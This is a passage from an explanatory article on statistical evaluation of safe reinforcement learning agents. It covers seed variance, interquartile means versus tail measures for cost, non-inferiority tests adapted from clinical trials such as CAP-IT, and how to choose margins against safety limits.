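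For the final success rate, evaluation noise made up 16% of the variance between seeds for the network with memory and 37% for the other. Most of the variation was therefore real, and reducing it required training more seeds. Reveron-Fonseca also recorded a yes/no verdict on whether each run had "acquired" the task, which required a success rate of at least 75% at two consecutive checks during training. Evaluation noise made up 76% of the variance in this verdict, and replaying the same saved networks changed it for 8 of the 30 runs with memory. To detect a difference of ten percentage points between the two kinds of network, a study would need 11 seeds if it compared final success rates and 93 if it compared verdicts. Evaluating each run three times instead of once would lower these numbers to 9 and 46, respectively.

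"Safe" is also a yes/no verdict based on a noisy number. Suppose a policy has a true mean cost of 22 and its episode costs have a standard deviation of 20, as assumed earlier. If researchers test it for 20 episodes, the measured mean will exceed the limit of 25 about one time in four. With 100 episodes this falls to about 7%, and with 1,000 it almost never happens. So a team that counts how many of its policies are within the limit should test each one for many episodes, which takes little compute compared with training.

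The 76% figure will not carry over to robots and hazards. The study covered one task, one algorithm and networks of at most about 11,000 parameters, and each check during training used a single attempt on each of 32 maps. But turning a score into a pass-or-fail verdict discards information there too, and the loss is greatest for policies near the threshold.

### From reward to cost

Cost should arguably vary less between seeds than reward does, because a Lagrangian algorithm keeps adjusting its penalty to steer every run's cost towards the same limit. CRAX offers some support. When Tomilin and colleagues varied the settings of PPO-Lagrangian, PPOPID and FOCOPS, the mean cost on Point Goal and Point Push stayed within about 1.5 of the limit in all but one configuration, while reward changed a great deal. On Point Push, changing one setting raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward from 25 to 81.

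This steering offers limited reassurance because it brings the mean close to the limit, where even a small error changes the verdict. OmniSafe's large standard deviations suggest that the steering sometimes fails. The CRAX figures are also means over three seeds, which could hide a bad run.

Reward and cost differ most in how extreme runs are treated. In a reward benchmark, a few very high scores can distort the average. Agarwal and colleagues cite the Atari game James Bond, on which two algorithms scored more than 50 times the human level, enough to dominate an average over 55 games. They recommend the interquartile mean (IQM), which pools the runs from all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. The IQM is less sensitive to outliers than the mean and needs far fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvement. It has since become a common way to report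 results.

When applied to cost, the interquartile mean (IQM) discards the runs that matter most, which are those with the highest costs. For example, if a method produces ten policies with mean episode costs of 11, 13, 15, 16, 17, 18, 19, 21, 60 and 90, the IQM leaves out the two lowest and the two highest and averages the other six.

| Summary of the ten runs | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean | 28.0 |
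| Median | 17.5 |
| Interquartile mean | 17.7 |
| Share of runs above 25 | 20% |
| Mean of the two worst runs | 75 |
| Mean excess over 25, counting safe runs as zero | 10 |

The mean is above the limit, but the IQM is well below it. If the two bad policies had costs of 600 and 900, the mean would have been 163 and the IQM would still have been 17.7. Pooling the tasks makes this worse. With ten runs on each of eight tasks, the IQM drops the 20 highest costs, so a method could break the limit in every run on two tasks without any of those runs entering the average. A bootstrap interval around the IQM would not reveal these violations either, because it describes the uncertainty about the middle half of the runs.

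This criticism applies only to using the IQM for cost, since Agarwal and colleagues designed it for reward. Jordan and colleagues prefer the mean even for reward when the aim is to find algorithms that work reliably on each problem, because the mean includes the worst runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* also recommends caution about excluding outlying agents. Scientists who study maze learning often exclude animals that perform badly, partly because they have identified genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Reinforcement learning researchers have no comparable knowledge about their agents.

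Two other tools from Agarwal and colleagues suit safety much better. One is a curve showing the share of runs that score above each threshold. When the curve is drawn for cost, its value at 25 is the share of unsafe policies, which is 20% in the example. The other is the optimality gap, the average amount by which runs fall short of a target, counting runs that exceed it as zero. The equivalent for cost is the mean excess over the limit, which Ray and colleagues had already used in Safety Gym.

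Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, had earlier proposed looking at the worst runs directly. They distinguish dispersion, the width of a distribution, from risk, the severity of its bad tail. They measure risk by CVaR and dispersion by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which they note cuts off the tails. They apply both measures within a training run, across runs, and across repeated trials of a finished policy. For cost, the CVaR across runs measures how bad a method's worst policies are. In the ten-run example, the CVaR of the worst fifth is 75.

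Chan and colleagues tested five algorithms on simulated robots, with 30 training runs for each algorithm and task. SAC and TD3 had similar median rewards, clearly the best of the five. But SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every measure during training, and the finished policies of both did relatively poorly on reliability. A high median reward therefore did not show that an algorithm was reliable. Researchers still use these reliability measures. For example, *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), a study of agents that protect computer networks, reports the interquartile range across training runs and the CVaR across trials of finished policies.

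Tail measures need more runs than a mean does. In the running example, the worst fifth of the five runs is a single policy, so the CVaR is just that policy's cost, 38. One such policy is not enough to tell whether the method fails in 5% of runs or in 40%. Listing all five costs is more informative than any summary of them, and Agarwal and colleagues also stress the importance of publishing the results of every run.

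### Can researchers afford more runs?

Jordan and colleagues found that reliably identifying the best of several algorithms may take hundreds or thousands of training runs, each with a different random seed. Researchers usually do one to five runs, and doing 100 would require at least 20 to 50 times as much computation. In their view, rigorous benchmarking is practical only for researchers who have thousands of processor cores and algorithms that finish in a few minutes. Yet 91% of the 144 empirical reinforcement learning papers they surveyed from NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference, included a benchmark comparison. They advise researchers to soften claims based on such comparisons and to put more effort into controlled experiments on how algorithms work.

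That advice only partly suits safety. An experiment that explains why the agent learns to cut through hazards in one training run out of five could be more useful than 20 more runs, because it may show how to prevent the failure. But a designer who wants to know how often a method fails still has to train it repeatedly and count the failures.

Faster simulators have weakened the argument that training many seeds takes too much computing time. On the three tasks where Tomilin and colleagues compared peak speeds, CRAX ran 25 to 180 times as fast as Safety-Gymnasium. They estimate that their full set of experiments takes two weeks on one graphics processor and would have taken close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium. One 500-million-step run of PPO on Reacher Reach takes 13 minutes, so 100 seeds would take about 22 hours, which is feasible for a team that wants to make a claim about one method on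 one task. Repeating the full set with 100 seeds instead of ten would take about 20 weeks on one processor, or two weeks on ten.

Agarwal and colleagues predicted in 2021 that more computing power was unlikely to solve the problem of too few training runs, since researchers were already struggling with 40-year-old video games and simple simulated robots. Later work by Tomilin and colleagues partly supports this prediction. They say they made their tasks harder because a faster simulator allows much longer training, and they used much more of the gain in speed for longer runs than for additional ones. Their runs last 500 million steps, compared with 10 million for the simpler robots in Safety Gym, while the number of seeds has risen from three to ten.

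## How does a non-inferiority test work, and how does it apply to a safety limit?

Researchers need a rule for deciding from an agent's measured costs whether it stays within the limit. Comparing the average cost across training runs with the limit ignores uncertainty. The usual significance test accounts for uncertainty, but it makes an agent easier to call safe when there is less data. Medical researchers had the same problem when they wanted to show that a shorter or gentler treatment was no worse than the standard one. They solved it by reversing the null hypothesis, which produced what is called a non-inferiority test.

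### Why "no significant difference" does not show "no worse"

An ordinary test comparing two treatments starts from the null hypothesis that they work equally well. If the p-value is above 0.05, researchers call the difference "not significant", and readers often conclude that there is no difference. Altman and Bland (1995) object in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* that such a trial has usually shown only a lack of evidence for a difference.

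One of their examples is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, the drug octreotide and an injection procedure called sclerotherapy. The investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but recruited 100. Even if the treatments had differed by the amount the investigators considered worthwhile, the trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result, which is the same chance a test at the 5% level has when there is no difference. The investigators nevertheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points in the cure rate.

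Small trials can also miss a real benefit. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack found a significant effect, but the combined data showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Altman and Bland say that doctors were slow to recognize the value of the main drug, streptokinase, because most of the trials had not reached significance.

The same mistake is easy to make with a safety limit. Suppose a team tests whether its agent's mean cost is significantly above 25. With five runs that vary as much as those in the running example, the average must exceed about 34 to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. With three runs and the same spread, it must exceed about 41. A team that wants to report "no significant violation" therefore has an incentive to train fewer agents.

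### Reversing the null hypothesis

In a non-inferiority test, the null hypothesis is that the new option is worse than the old one by at least a set margin. Investigators fix this margin before seeing the data, as the largest worsening they will accept. To reject the null hypothesis, they must rule out a difference that large, and a small or careless study is usually too imprecise to do so.

CAP-IT, a trial at 29 hospitals in the UK and Ireland, is an example of a non-inferiority test. In *Effect of Amoxicillin Dose and Treatment Duration on the Need for Antibiotic Retreatment*, Bielicki, Stöhr and colleagues (2021) asked whether young children with pneumonia need seven days of the antibiotic amoxicillin when they leave hospital, or only three. They randomly assigned 824 children to three or seven days, and the three-day group took a placebo for the remaining four. The main outcome was whether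 a child needed another antibiotic for a respiratory infection within 28 days. The margin was 8 percentage points, so the null hypothesis was that the shorter course would lead to at least eight more retreated children in every hundred.

In both groups, 12.5% of the children needed retreatment, and the difference before rounding was 0.1 percentage points. The full report of the trial, *Amoxicillin duration and dose for community-acquired pneumonia in children* (Barratt, Bielicki and colleagues, 2021), gives a 90% confidence interval of −3.8 to +3.9 for the difference. The upper end is below the 8-point margin, so the investigators rejected the null hypothesis and declared the three-day course non-inferior.

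The interval is 90% rather than 95% because only its upper end matters for the decision. A 90% interval leaves 5% on each side, so its upper end is also a one-sided 95% upper confidence bound. Comparing this bound with the margin is equivalent to running the test. Hemerik (2026) explains in *Multiple Testing* that a confidence interval can be built from all the values that a test would not reject. Among increases at or above the margin of 8, 8 is the hardest to rule out, and data that rule it out also rule out every larger increase.

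The table compares the CAP-IT result with three invented ones.

| 90% interval for the increase in retreatment (percentage points) | Includes zero? | Conclusion with a margin of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| −3.8 to +3.9 (CAP-IT) | Yes | Non-inferior |
| −5 to +12 | Yes | No conclusion |
| +1 to +6 | No | Non-inferior, though probably slightly worse |
| +9 to +15 | No | Unacceptably worse |

An ordinary test would treat the first two results alike, although only the first rules out a serious increase. The third shows that a treatment can be measurably worse and still pass, because non-inferior means "not worse by more than the margin".

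The conclusion also covers only the outcome tested. In CAP-IT, coughs lasted a median of 12 days with the short course and 10 with the long one. The conclusion depends on the margin too, which the investigators raised from 4 points to 8 during the trial, after early data showed that retreatment was much more common than expected. The duration result would have passed narrowly with a margin of 4, but a parallel comparison of a low and a high dose would have been borderline, because its upper bound was 4.0.

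### Testing against a fixed limit

A safety limit needs no second treatment for comparison. For a method claim about the mean, the null hypothesis is that the method's true mean cost is at or above the limit:

J_C ≥ d.

The claim stands if the upper confidence bound for J_C is below d. With R training runs whose mean costs have average m and standard deviation s, the simplest one-sided 95% bound is

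m + t × s/√R.

The value t comes from Student's t distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom, and it is larger for small samples because s is then a poor estimate of the true spread. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for engineering students, Krishnamachari (2026) suggests the corresponding t-test for checking whether a system's mean delay is below a promised 100 milliseconds.

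In the running example, the five run means have an average of 22.2 and a standard deviation of 9.28, so the standard error is 9.28/√5 = 4.15. For five runs t is 2.13, which gives an upper bound of

22.2 + 2.13 × 4.15 ≈ 31.

The average is below the limit of 25, but the result does not pass the test. The p-value is about 0.27, so a method whose true mean was exactly 25 would produce a result at least this favourable about 27% of the time. With the same spread, the five runs would have needed an average of about 16 or lower to pass.

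This result doesn't show that the method is unsafe, because the lower confidence bound is about 13 and would have to be above 25. The data are compatible with a true mean of 15, which is well within the limit, and with one of 30, which exceeds it. Hemerik writes that, as a general rule, researchers who fail to reject a null hypothesis "do not make a claim at all". The team should report that five runs were not enough to decide whether the method is safe.

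Comparing the average over seeds with the limit never gives this answer, because the average always falls on one side of the limit. It also produces many false positives. If a method's true mean is exactly 25, its average over a few runs will be below 25 about half the time, whereas the t-test is designed to pass such a method only 5% of the time. If the true mean is 27 and the standard error is 4.15, the average will still be below the limit about 30% of the time.

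A method can still pass the test by luck. If the team had stopped after three runs, three of the ten possible sets of runs would have passed the t-test, all of them without the run that scored 38. For example, the runs that scored 14, 18 and 19 have an upper bound of 21.5. The t bound also assumes that run means are roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful if a method occasionally fails badly.

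#### The limit as the margin

In this form of the test, the safety limit replaces the margin. CAP-IT needed a margin because no trial can prove that two retreatment rates are exactly equal, so the investigators had to decide how much worse was still acceptable. A safety limit is already the highest acceptable cost. If the team added a margin of 5 to the limit of 25 and tested against 30, a method with a true mean cost of 28 would almost always pass, given enough training runs, even though it violates the limit.

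The closest medical design is the single-arm trial, in which every patient receives the new treatment and investigators compare the results with a performance goal, such as a maximum complication rate based on experience with earlier treatments. Regulators accept such trials for some medical devices, including replacement heart valves. The main weakness of these trials is that a device may meet the goal because the patients were unusually healthy, which is hard to detect without a control group. Similarly, an agent can meet its limit because its test environment is unusually easy.

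#### What counts as one observation

A test against a limit depends on counting independent observations correctly. Krishnamachari gives the example of a student who simulates a million data packets in one run of a network and reports a sample size of a million. The packets share one network and one random seed, so they are a million observations of a single experimental unit. Treating them as independent makes the interval far too narrow.

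In the running example, this error could reverse the verdict. Suppose the team tests each of its five policies for 100 episodes, with a standard deviation of 20 across each policy's episodes. If it pools all 500 episodes and treats them as independent, the upper bound falls from 31 to about 23.8, and the method appears to pass. But that bound applies only to the average of these five policies, so it cannot support a claim about the method.

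Episodes are the right unit for a claim about a policy, because the policy is already fixed. A policy with a measured mean cost of 22 over 100 episodes, and the same standard deviation, has an upper bound of 25.3 and narrowly fails. With the same mean over 200 episodes, its upper bound is 24.3 and it passes.

### Testing against a reference agent

Sometimes nobody can justify an absolute limit, but there is an existing system that people already accept. A warehouse that wants to replace its robots' control software may only need to know that the new version isn't appreciably more dangerous. This is the original medical form of the test, and its null hypothesis is

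J_C(new) − J_C(reference) ≥ margin.

The claim stands if the upper confidence bound for the difference is below the margin.

Suppose the five runs in the running example come from the new method, and five runs of the reference method have mean costs of 16, 20, 21, 24 and 29. The new method averages 22.2 and the reference method 22.0. An ordinary test finds nothing close to a significant difference, but that doesn't show that the methods are equally safe. The standard error of the difference is 4.7, larger than for either method alone, because both averages are uncertain. A t-test that allows the methods to have different spreads gives an upper bound of about 9.3 for the difference. With a margin of 5, the new method doesn't pass, because the bound is above the margin.

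Researchers can sometimes reduce this uncertainty by pairing. Krishnamachari recommends running both methods under the same conditions and analysing the differences, which removes variation that the two share. This works well for evaluating agents, because researchers can test both methods on the same floor layouts. Pairing training runs by seed is less promising, because even runs of the same algorithm that start identically can end with unrelated scores.

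The team should also retrain the reference method as part of the study, because a published figure may come from different code, and that difference alone can make the new method look safer.

Showing that an agent is non-inferior to a reference does not show that it is within an absolute limit. Suppose the limit is 25 and the reference has a true mean cost of 30. A new method with a true mean cost of 33 is non-inferior at a margin of 5, but both exceed the limit. A team that wants to claim its agent is within the limit needs the fixed-limit test, even if it also compares the agent with a reference.

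### Could the study have exposed an unsafe agent?

Passing a non-inferiority test means little if a bad option would also have passed. In clinical trials, assay sensitivity is a study's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective one. It matters less in a trial meant to show that one treatment is better, because an insensitive trial will usually fail to show any difference, whereas in a non-inferiority trial, anything that makes the treatments look alike helps the new one pass.

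According to Bielicki and colleagues, for example, bacteria have been causally implicated in only about a third of pneumonia cases among children under five admitted to hospital. Antibiotics do not treat viral infections, so many of the children in CAP-IT might have recovered equally well with three days of amoxicillin, seven days or none. The trial had no placebo-only group to show how much amoxicillin helped.

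The investigators anticipated the problem and planned a separate analysis of the children with more severe illness, who were more likely to benefit from treatment. In this group, the upper bound was 7.4 percentage points for the shorter course, which is within the margin of 8, and 10 for the lower dose, which is outside it. The evidence for the lower dose is therefore weakest in the group where a difference would be easiest to see. But this group had fewer than half of the children, so a wider interval was to be expected, and the result doesn't show that the lower dose is worse for them.

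A safety test has the same weakness if the environment rarely gives an agent a reason to act unsafely. The hazards may be few or far from the goal, or the limit may be generous. The simplest check is to add an unconstrained control arm by training the same algorithm with no cost limit and testing it in the same way. If the control also meets the limit, the task cannot show that the safety method works.

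CRAX, the benchmark of eight simulated tasks described earlier, includes such a control. The table shows the mean episode costs that Tomilin and colleagues report for the easiest level of each task, where the cost limit is 25.

| Task | PPO (no limit) | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid Velocity | 1,153.0 | 12.0 |
| Point Push | 227.7 | 17.6 |
| Point Goal | 100.4 | 24.9 |
| Reacher Reach | 84.8 | 23.9 |
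| Spider Lift | 59.5 | 9.6 |
| Point Circle | 45.0 | 25.3 |
| Humanoid Height | 20.2 | 6.4 |
| Walker Pathway | 15.0 | 16.6 |

On Humanoid Velocity, PPO-Lagrangian's low cost is impressive because the same algorithm without a limit has almost 100 times the cost. On Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway, unconstrained PPO also meets the limit, so a pass is poor evidence for any safety method. PPO-Lagrangian even has a slightly higher cost than unconstrained PPO on Walker Pathway. Tomilin and colleagues note that the limit "is not binding there", but they still count both tasks when they summarize how often each algorithm was safe. They also count Humanoid Height as a win for PPO, which had the highest reward of any agent within the limit.

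Unsafe behavior is easier to detect at the harder levels. On Walker Pathway, PPO's cost rises to 21.8 at the middle level and 36.7 at the hardest, so it exceeds the limit only at the hardest level. On Humanoid Height, its cost is already 52.1 at the middle level. Designers can therefore restore a task's sensitivity by adding hazards or tightening the limit. The control's average cost is also uncertain, so a cautious designer would check that its lower confidence bound is above the limit before relying on the task.

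The best control is usually the algorithm under test with only its constraint removed. When Tomilin and colleagues trained SAC, another unconstrained algorithm, on the easiest level of Humanoid Height, it exceeded the limit, while its constrained version, SACLag, stayed within it. Some unsafe agents therefore fail this task, and SACLag's pass is better evidence that its constraint works than PPO-Lagrangian's pass is.

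Comparison with an unconstrained control cannot identify agents that stay safe by doing nothing. On the hardest level of Spider Lift, where a six-legged robot may put only its two middle feet on the ground, PPO, the unconstrained control, has a cost of 135.9, so the task is clearly demanding. Five of the safe algorithms have costs below 2, but their rewards are at most 0.1, compared with PPO's 15.6. They meet the safety limit because they have barely learned to walk. To exclude such agents, researchers can also require a minimum reward, fixed in advance like the limit.

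### Non-inferiority tests in recent machine learning papers

Several machine learning papers from 2025 and 2026 use or recommend this kind of test, mostly for classifiers. Krishnamachari recommends it for the many engineering papers that claim to achieve the same performance with fewer resources. In a worked example, the claim is that a simple scheduler matches a heavier one to within 2% in mean delay. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.1% to +1.4%, which supports the claim.

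In *Suitability Filter*, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) built a tool that uses a non-inferiority test to decide whether a classifier will work on a customer's data. The null hypothesis is that accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen margin. The tool returns only "suitable" or "inconclusive", so a failed test doesn't mean the classifier is bad. The customer's data don't include the correct answers, so the tool has to estimate the classifier's accuracy. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates may be unreliable on new kinds of data, and in that case the test's error rate is no longer guaranteed.

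*DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial detector of AI-generated speech from Resemble AI, which employs three of the paper's four authors. It used an equivalence test, the two-sided version of a non-inferiority test, in which the whole interval must lie within the margin. With 10,240 recordings and a margin of two percentage points, the detector passed every comparison between groups of speakers and between kinds of content.

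Müller and colleagues found that accuracy was 98.7% for speakers from the eastern United States and 97.7% for those from the west. The interval for this difference, 0.3 to 1.7 points, lies within the margin, so the comparison passes the equivalence test. The paper concludes that accuracy is "indifferent to" region, but the interval excludes zero, which indicates a small difference, and the error rate was nearly twice as high for western speakers. As a check, Müller and colleagues also split sets of 2,560 recordings at random into halves. Two of the four pairs of halves failed the test, although they differed only by chance. A comparison can therefore fail just because the sample is too small. The intervals may also be too narrow, since they treat all the recordings as independent even though many share a sentence or a voice.

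In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) studied models that choose between options and assign a probability to each. Laya, a freely available model, needed between 250 and 8,000 labelled examples, depending on the subject, to become non-inferior to Jev, a commercial one. On a dataset called LIAR2, no number they tried was enough.

The same study also compared decisions based on an estimate with decisions based on a confidence bound. Software can let a model act alone whenever the model's probability is above a threshold, which is chosen so that a required share of those decisions, such as 95%, will be correct. Brom and Weigang compared two ways of choosing the threshold from a sample of past decisions. The first used only the measured accuracy, which is like comparing a mean cost with a limit, and it missed the required accuracy in 147 of 190 evaluations. The second, a procedure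 called Learn then Test, accepted a threshold only if a statistical test supported it, and it met the required accuracy in all 190.

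## How should the margin be chosen?

A larger margin makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass. In the earlier comparison with a reference agent, the upper bound for the new method's extra cost was 9.3, so the method fails with a margin of 5 and passes with a margin of 10. A team therefore needs a reason for its margin that would convince someone who doubts that the method is safe.

### How drug regulators derive a margin

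Regulators developed their approach for trials in which a placebo would be unethical because an effective treatment already exists. Investigators compare the new drug with the existing one and have to infer that the new drug would also have beaten a placebo. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on these trials, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), uses two quantities. M1 is the existing drug's whole effect compared with a placebo. If the new drug falls short of the existing one by less than M1, it must have some effect of its own. M2 is the largest loss of effect that doctors would accept. It can't be larger than M1, and it usually serves as the margin.

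Reteplase, which dissolves blood clots after a heart attack, is one of the FDA's examples. Earlier placebo trials had found that the reference drug, streptokinase, lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower 95% confidence bound of 2.1. The FDA used the lower bound as M1 and required a new drug to keep at least half of this benefit, which gave an M2 of 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase in the death rate that large, and the FDA approved the drug. Because M1 is a lower bound, less precise past data give a smaller margin, which makes the test harder to pass.

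The derivation relies on the constancy assumption that the reference still has the effect it had in the earlier trials. This may be false because medical care changes. Trials of ACE inhibitors for heart failure, for example, took place before several other heart drugs became standard, and nobody knows whether ACE inhibitors help as much when added to those drugs. If M1 is 10 points but the reference's present effect is only 4, a new drug that is 5 points worse than the reference is worse than a placebo.

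Researchers who train agents can avoid this assumption by training the unconstrained control described earlier, their counterpart of a placebo, alongside the new and reference agents. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) describes such a three-arm design as scientifically ideal but often hard to justify ethically, an objection that does not apply in a simulator.

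### The heart-risk rule for diabetes drugs

The FDA's 2016 guidance covers effectiveness and makes no recommendations about safety. For safety comparisons, the European Medicines Agency asks for a clinical reason for the margin, such as an acceptable increase in risk. The closest medical precedent for a safety limit is the FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), guidance on whether new drugs for type 2 diabetes harm the heart. It used the risk ratio, the risk of events such as heart attacks with the new drug divided by the risk in the comparison group. According to the FDA's summary for a 2018 advisory meeting, the upper end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval had to be below 1.8 before approval, and below 1.3 to conclude that there was no unacceptable increase in risk.

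The lower bound takes far more data to meet. If a drug has no effect on the heart, a trial with two equal groups needs about 122 heart events to have a 90% chance of ruling out a ratio of 1.8, and about 611 to rule out 1.3. Even with 611 events, the observed ratio has to be below about 1.11 to rule out 1.3.

Companies seeking approval for diabetes drugs collected little heart data before 2008, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Panel Will Reckon With Need For Diabetes Drug CV Risk* (2018), a trade press article. By late 2018, they had completed large outcome trials for eight drugs. RAPS's *FDA revamps safety testing for new type 2 diabetes* reports that none of the trials under the FDA's 2008 guidance found an increased risk of heart events caused by poor blood supply, and some found a lower risk. In March 2020, the FDA (2020) announced a draft that replaced that guidance. Pink Sheet reported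 that companies could skip the heart trials but would have to study patients for longer and look for a wider range of harms.

We can't tell from this history whether the bounds were well chosen. The rule may have been unnecessary, or may have discouraged companies from developing riskier drugs. But a similar two-stage rule could suit agents. A company could meet a loose bound before running a robot in a fenced area, and a tight one before releasing it widely. The first deployment would have to be small, since meeting a bound of 1.8 doesn't rule out harm almost 80% greater than the reference causes.

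### Absolute and relative margins

A margin can be a difference between two rates or a ratio of them, and the choice matters most when violations are rare. The ISAR-SAFE trial compared six and twelve months of the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel in patients who had received a stent to hold an artery open. Its margin was 2 percentage points. The investigators expected serious events in 10% of patients, so the margin would have allowed 12%, a relative increase of a fifth. The actual rate was only 1.6%, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ISAR-SAFE* (2014), and the investigators stopped the trial early. At that rate, the same margin allows 3.6%, more than double.

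*Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* (Quartagno, Walker and colleagues, 2019) reports that the results met the absolute margin but were also consistent with a threefold increase in risk, so the investigators did not conclude non-inferiority. The threefold figure looks too high for the main outcome, whose upper bound was an increase of 0.5 points, about a third of 1.6%. But a 2-point margin does permit a threefold increase when the reference rate is 1%.

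Quartagno and colleagues propose fixing in advance a margin for every possible reference rate, forming a curve they call a non-inferiority frontier. Their preferred curve keeps the difference in arcsin√p between the reference rate and the highest allowed rate constant, where p is the rate as a fraction. This makes a trial's power almost independent of the reference rate. The table applies three kinds of margin to an agent's collision rate, all of which would allow 12% if the reference agent collided in 10% of episodes.

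| Reference agent's collision rate | Highest rate with a 2-point margin | Highest rate with a ratio of 1.2 | Highest rate with the arcsine curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 1.6% | 3.6% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 3% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.12% | 0.4% |

In the last row, the 2-point margin would accept an agent that collides 21 times as often as the reference.

The FDA moved to relative margins for clot-dissolving drugs because death rates were falling, which made a fixed margin in percentage points too generous. In the trial of tenecteplase, a later drug, the margin was a death-rate ratio of 1.14, and the upper bound was 1.104.

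A ratio isn't always better. If every collision does the same damage, an increase in the collision rate from 5% to 10% adds as much harm as an increase from 45% to 50%. Ratios also become impractical for very safe agents. Showing that a policy's collision rate is less than 1.2 times a reference rate of 0.1% takes about a million episodes, which is feasible only in a fast simulator. If the reference never collides, the ratio is undefined. A sensible compromise is to run a pilot study to find out roughly how often the reference fails, then set an absolute margin based on the harm involved.

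### What could justify a margin for an agent?

The strongest way to justify a margin is by the harm that a unit of cost represents. Suppose each step in a hazard damages about $2 of stock, and a warehouse owner will accept $10 of extra damage per trip in return for faster deliveries. The margin is then 5. The same reasoning can set the limit d itself when there is no reference agent. It doesn't work for most benchmarks, because their hazards are simulated and damage nothing. We therefore can't tell from Safety Gym's limit of 25 whether a robot would be safe enough to use.

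Another possible anchor is the violation rate of the system that the agent will replace. If the warehouse's present software causes four collisions per 1,000 trips, the owner might accept one more. This is easy to explain, but people may tolerate the present system only because nobody has told them how often it fails. The comparison also relies on the constancy assumption again if the old rate comes from a real warehouse and the new one from a simulator, so the team should run both systems in the same environment.

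The third candidate is the cost gap between an unconstrained and a constrained agent, which corresponds to M1. Taking half of this gap, as the FDA often does for heart drugs, can allow costs far above the limit. In the earlier CRAX benchmark results, unconstrained PPO had a mean cost of 100.4 on Point Goal and PPO-Lagrangian had 24.9. Half the gap is about 38, so a new method with a mean cost of almost 63 could still count as non-inferior, although the limit is 25. On Humanoid Velocity, its mean cost could exceed 580. On Walker Pathway, the constrained agent had the higher cost, so there is no effect to preserve and no valid margin.

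The European Medicines Agency does not accept a fraction of the effect as a clinical justification in itself, because a large effect doesn't make a large loss acceptable. Olivas-Martinez, Gao and Janes (2025), in *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives*, worry instead that requiring a new drug to keep half the effect can be too strict. They use the example of cabotegravir, an injection that prevents about 92.8% of HIV infections and so leaves 7.2% of the placebo rate. On the logarithmic scale they use, half of that effect leaves √0.072, or about 27%, of the placebo rate, so a new drug would have to prevent at least 73.2% of infections. They suggest requiring only 30%, the standard in earlier placebo trials, because a cheaper or more convenient drug could still do a lot of good.

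This argument is weaker for agents. A less effective drug may help people who would otherwise take nothing, whereas a warehouse that rejects a new agent can keep the safer one it already has. The half-effect rule is also too lenient on a logarithmic scale, since it would still allow a cost of 50 on Point Goal. The cost gap is better used as the maximum margin, because with a larger one even an unconstrained agent could pass. Below that maximum, the margin should depend on how much harm exceeding the safety limit would cause.

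Teams may also want a wider margin for an agent that earns more reward. The FDA allows a larger M2 if the new drug has a demonstrated advantage, but the European Medicines Agency doesn't let investigators justify a wider margin by assuming an advantage when they plan a trial. The European position is safer for agents, since reward and cost tend to rise together.

### A margin that grows with noise

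A rule from October 2026 shows how a margin can depend on measurement error. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, used reinforcement learning to train image generators, and tested whether a cheap source of reward was non-inferior to an expensive judge that scored every image. Their study concerns image quality, but a safety team could easily copy the rule. The margin is

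max{½ × [U(judge) − U(no judge)], 2 × SE}.

U is a benchmark score, and SE is the standard error of the untrained model's score, estimated with a bootstrap over the benchmark's prompts.

In principle, a team could benefit from noisy measurement, because the SE term widens the margin. Testing the untrained model on a quarter of the prompts would roughly double its standard error, and therefore this term. If the comparison is equally noisy, its confidence interval also widens, which offsets some or all of the benefit. But a team could test the untrained model on few prompts and everything else on many, which would widen the margin without widening that interval. Under the FDA's approach, noise narrows the margin, because M1 is a lower confidence bound.

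The SE term had no effect on Chen and Pan's results because half the judge's effect was larger than the SE term in all four combinations of their two generators and two benchmarks.

| Generator and benchmark | Half the judge's effect | Twice the standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-RAE, GenEval | 5.55 | 2.70 |
| Scale-RAE, DPG-Bench | 2.25 | 1.16 |
| Show-o2, GenEval | 3.70 | 2.30 |
| Show-o2, DPG-Bench | 1.90 | 0.96 |

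The choice of "no judge" baseline matters more. Training without the judge made the generators worse, so using that as the baseline makes the judge's effect look larger. With the untrained model as the baseline, the half-effects fall to 3.25, 1.05, 1.90 and 0.45, and the SE term sets the margin in three of the four cases. In the last case the margin would be 0.96, slightly more than the judge's whole effect of 0.90, which breaks the FDA's rule that M2 must not exceed M1. Chen and Pan's main conclusion still holds, because their full method also passes at margins of twice the standard error.

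A team that sets the margin as a multiple of the standard error can get a more lenient margin by doing fewer runs. In the earlier example, the mean cost of the reference agent's five runs has a standard error of 2.2, and a margin of twice the standard error would be 4.3. With only two runs and the same spread, the margin would be 6.9. It is safer to use the smaller of a harm-based margin and a fraction of M1's lower bound. If the data are too noisy to meet that margin, the team needs more runs.

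### Margins chosen after the data

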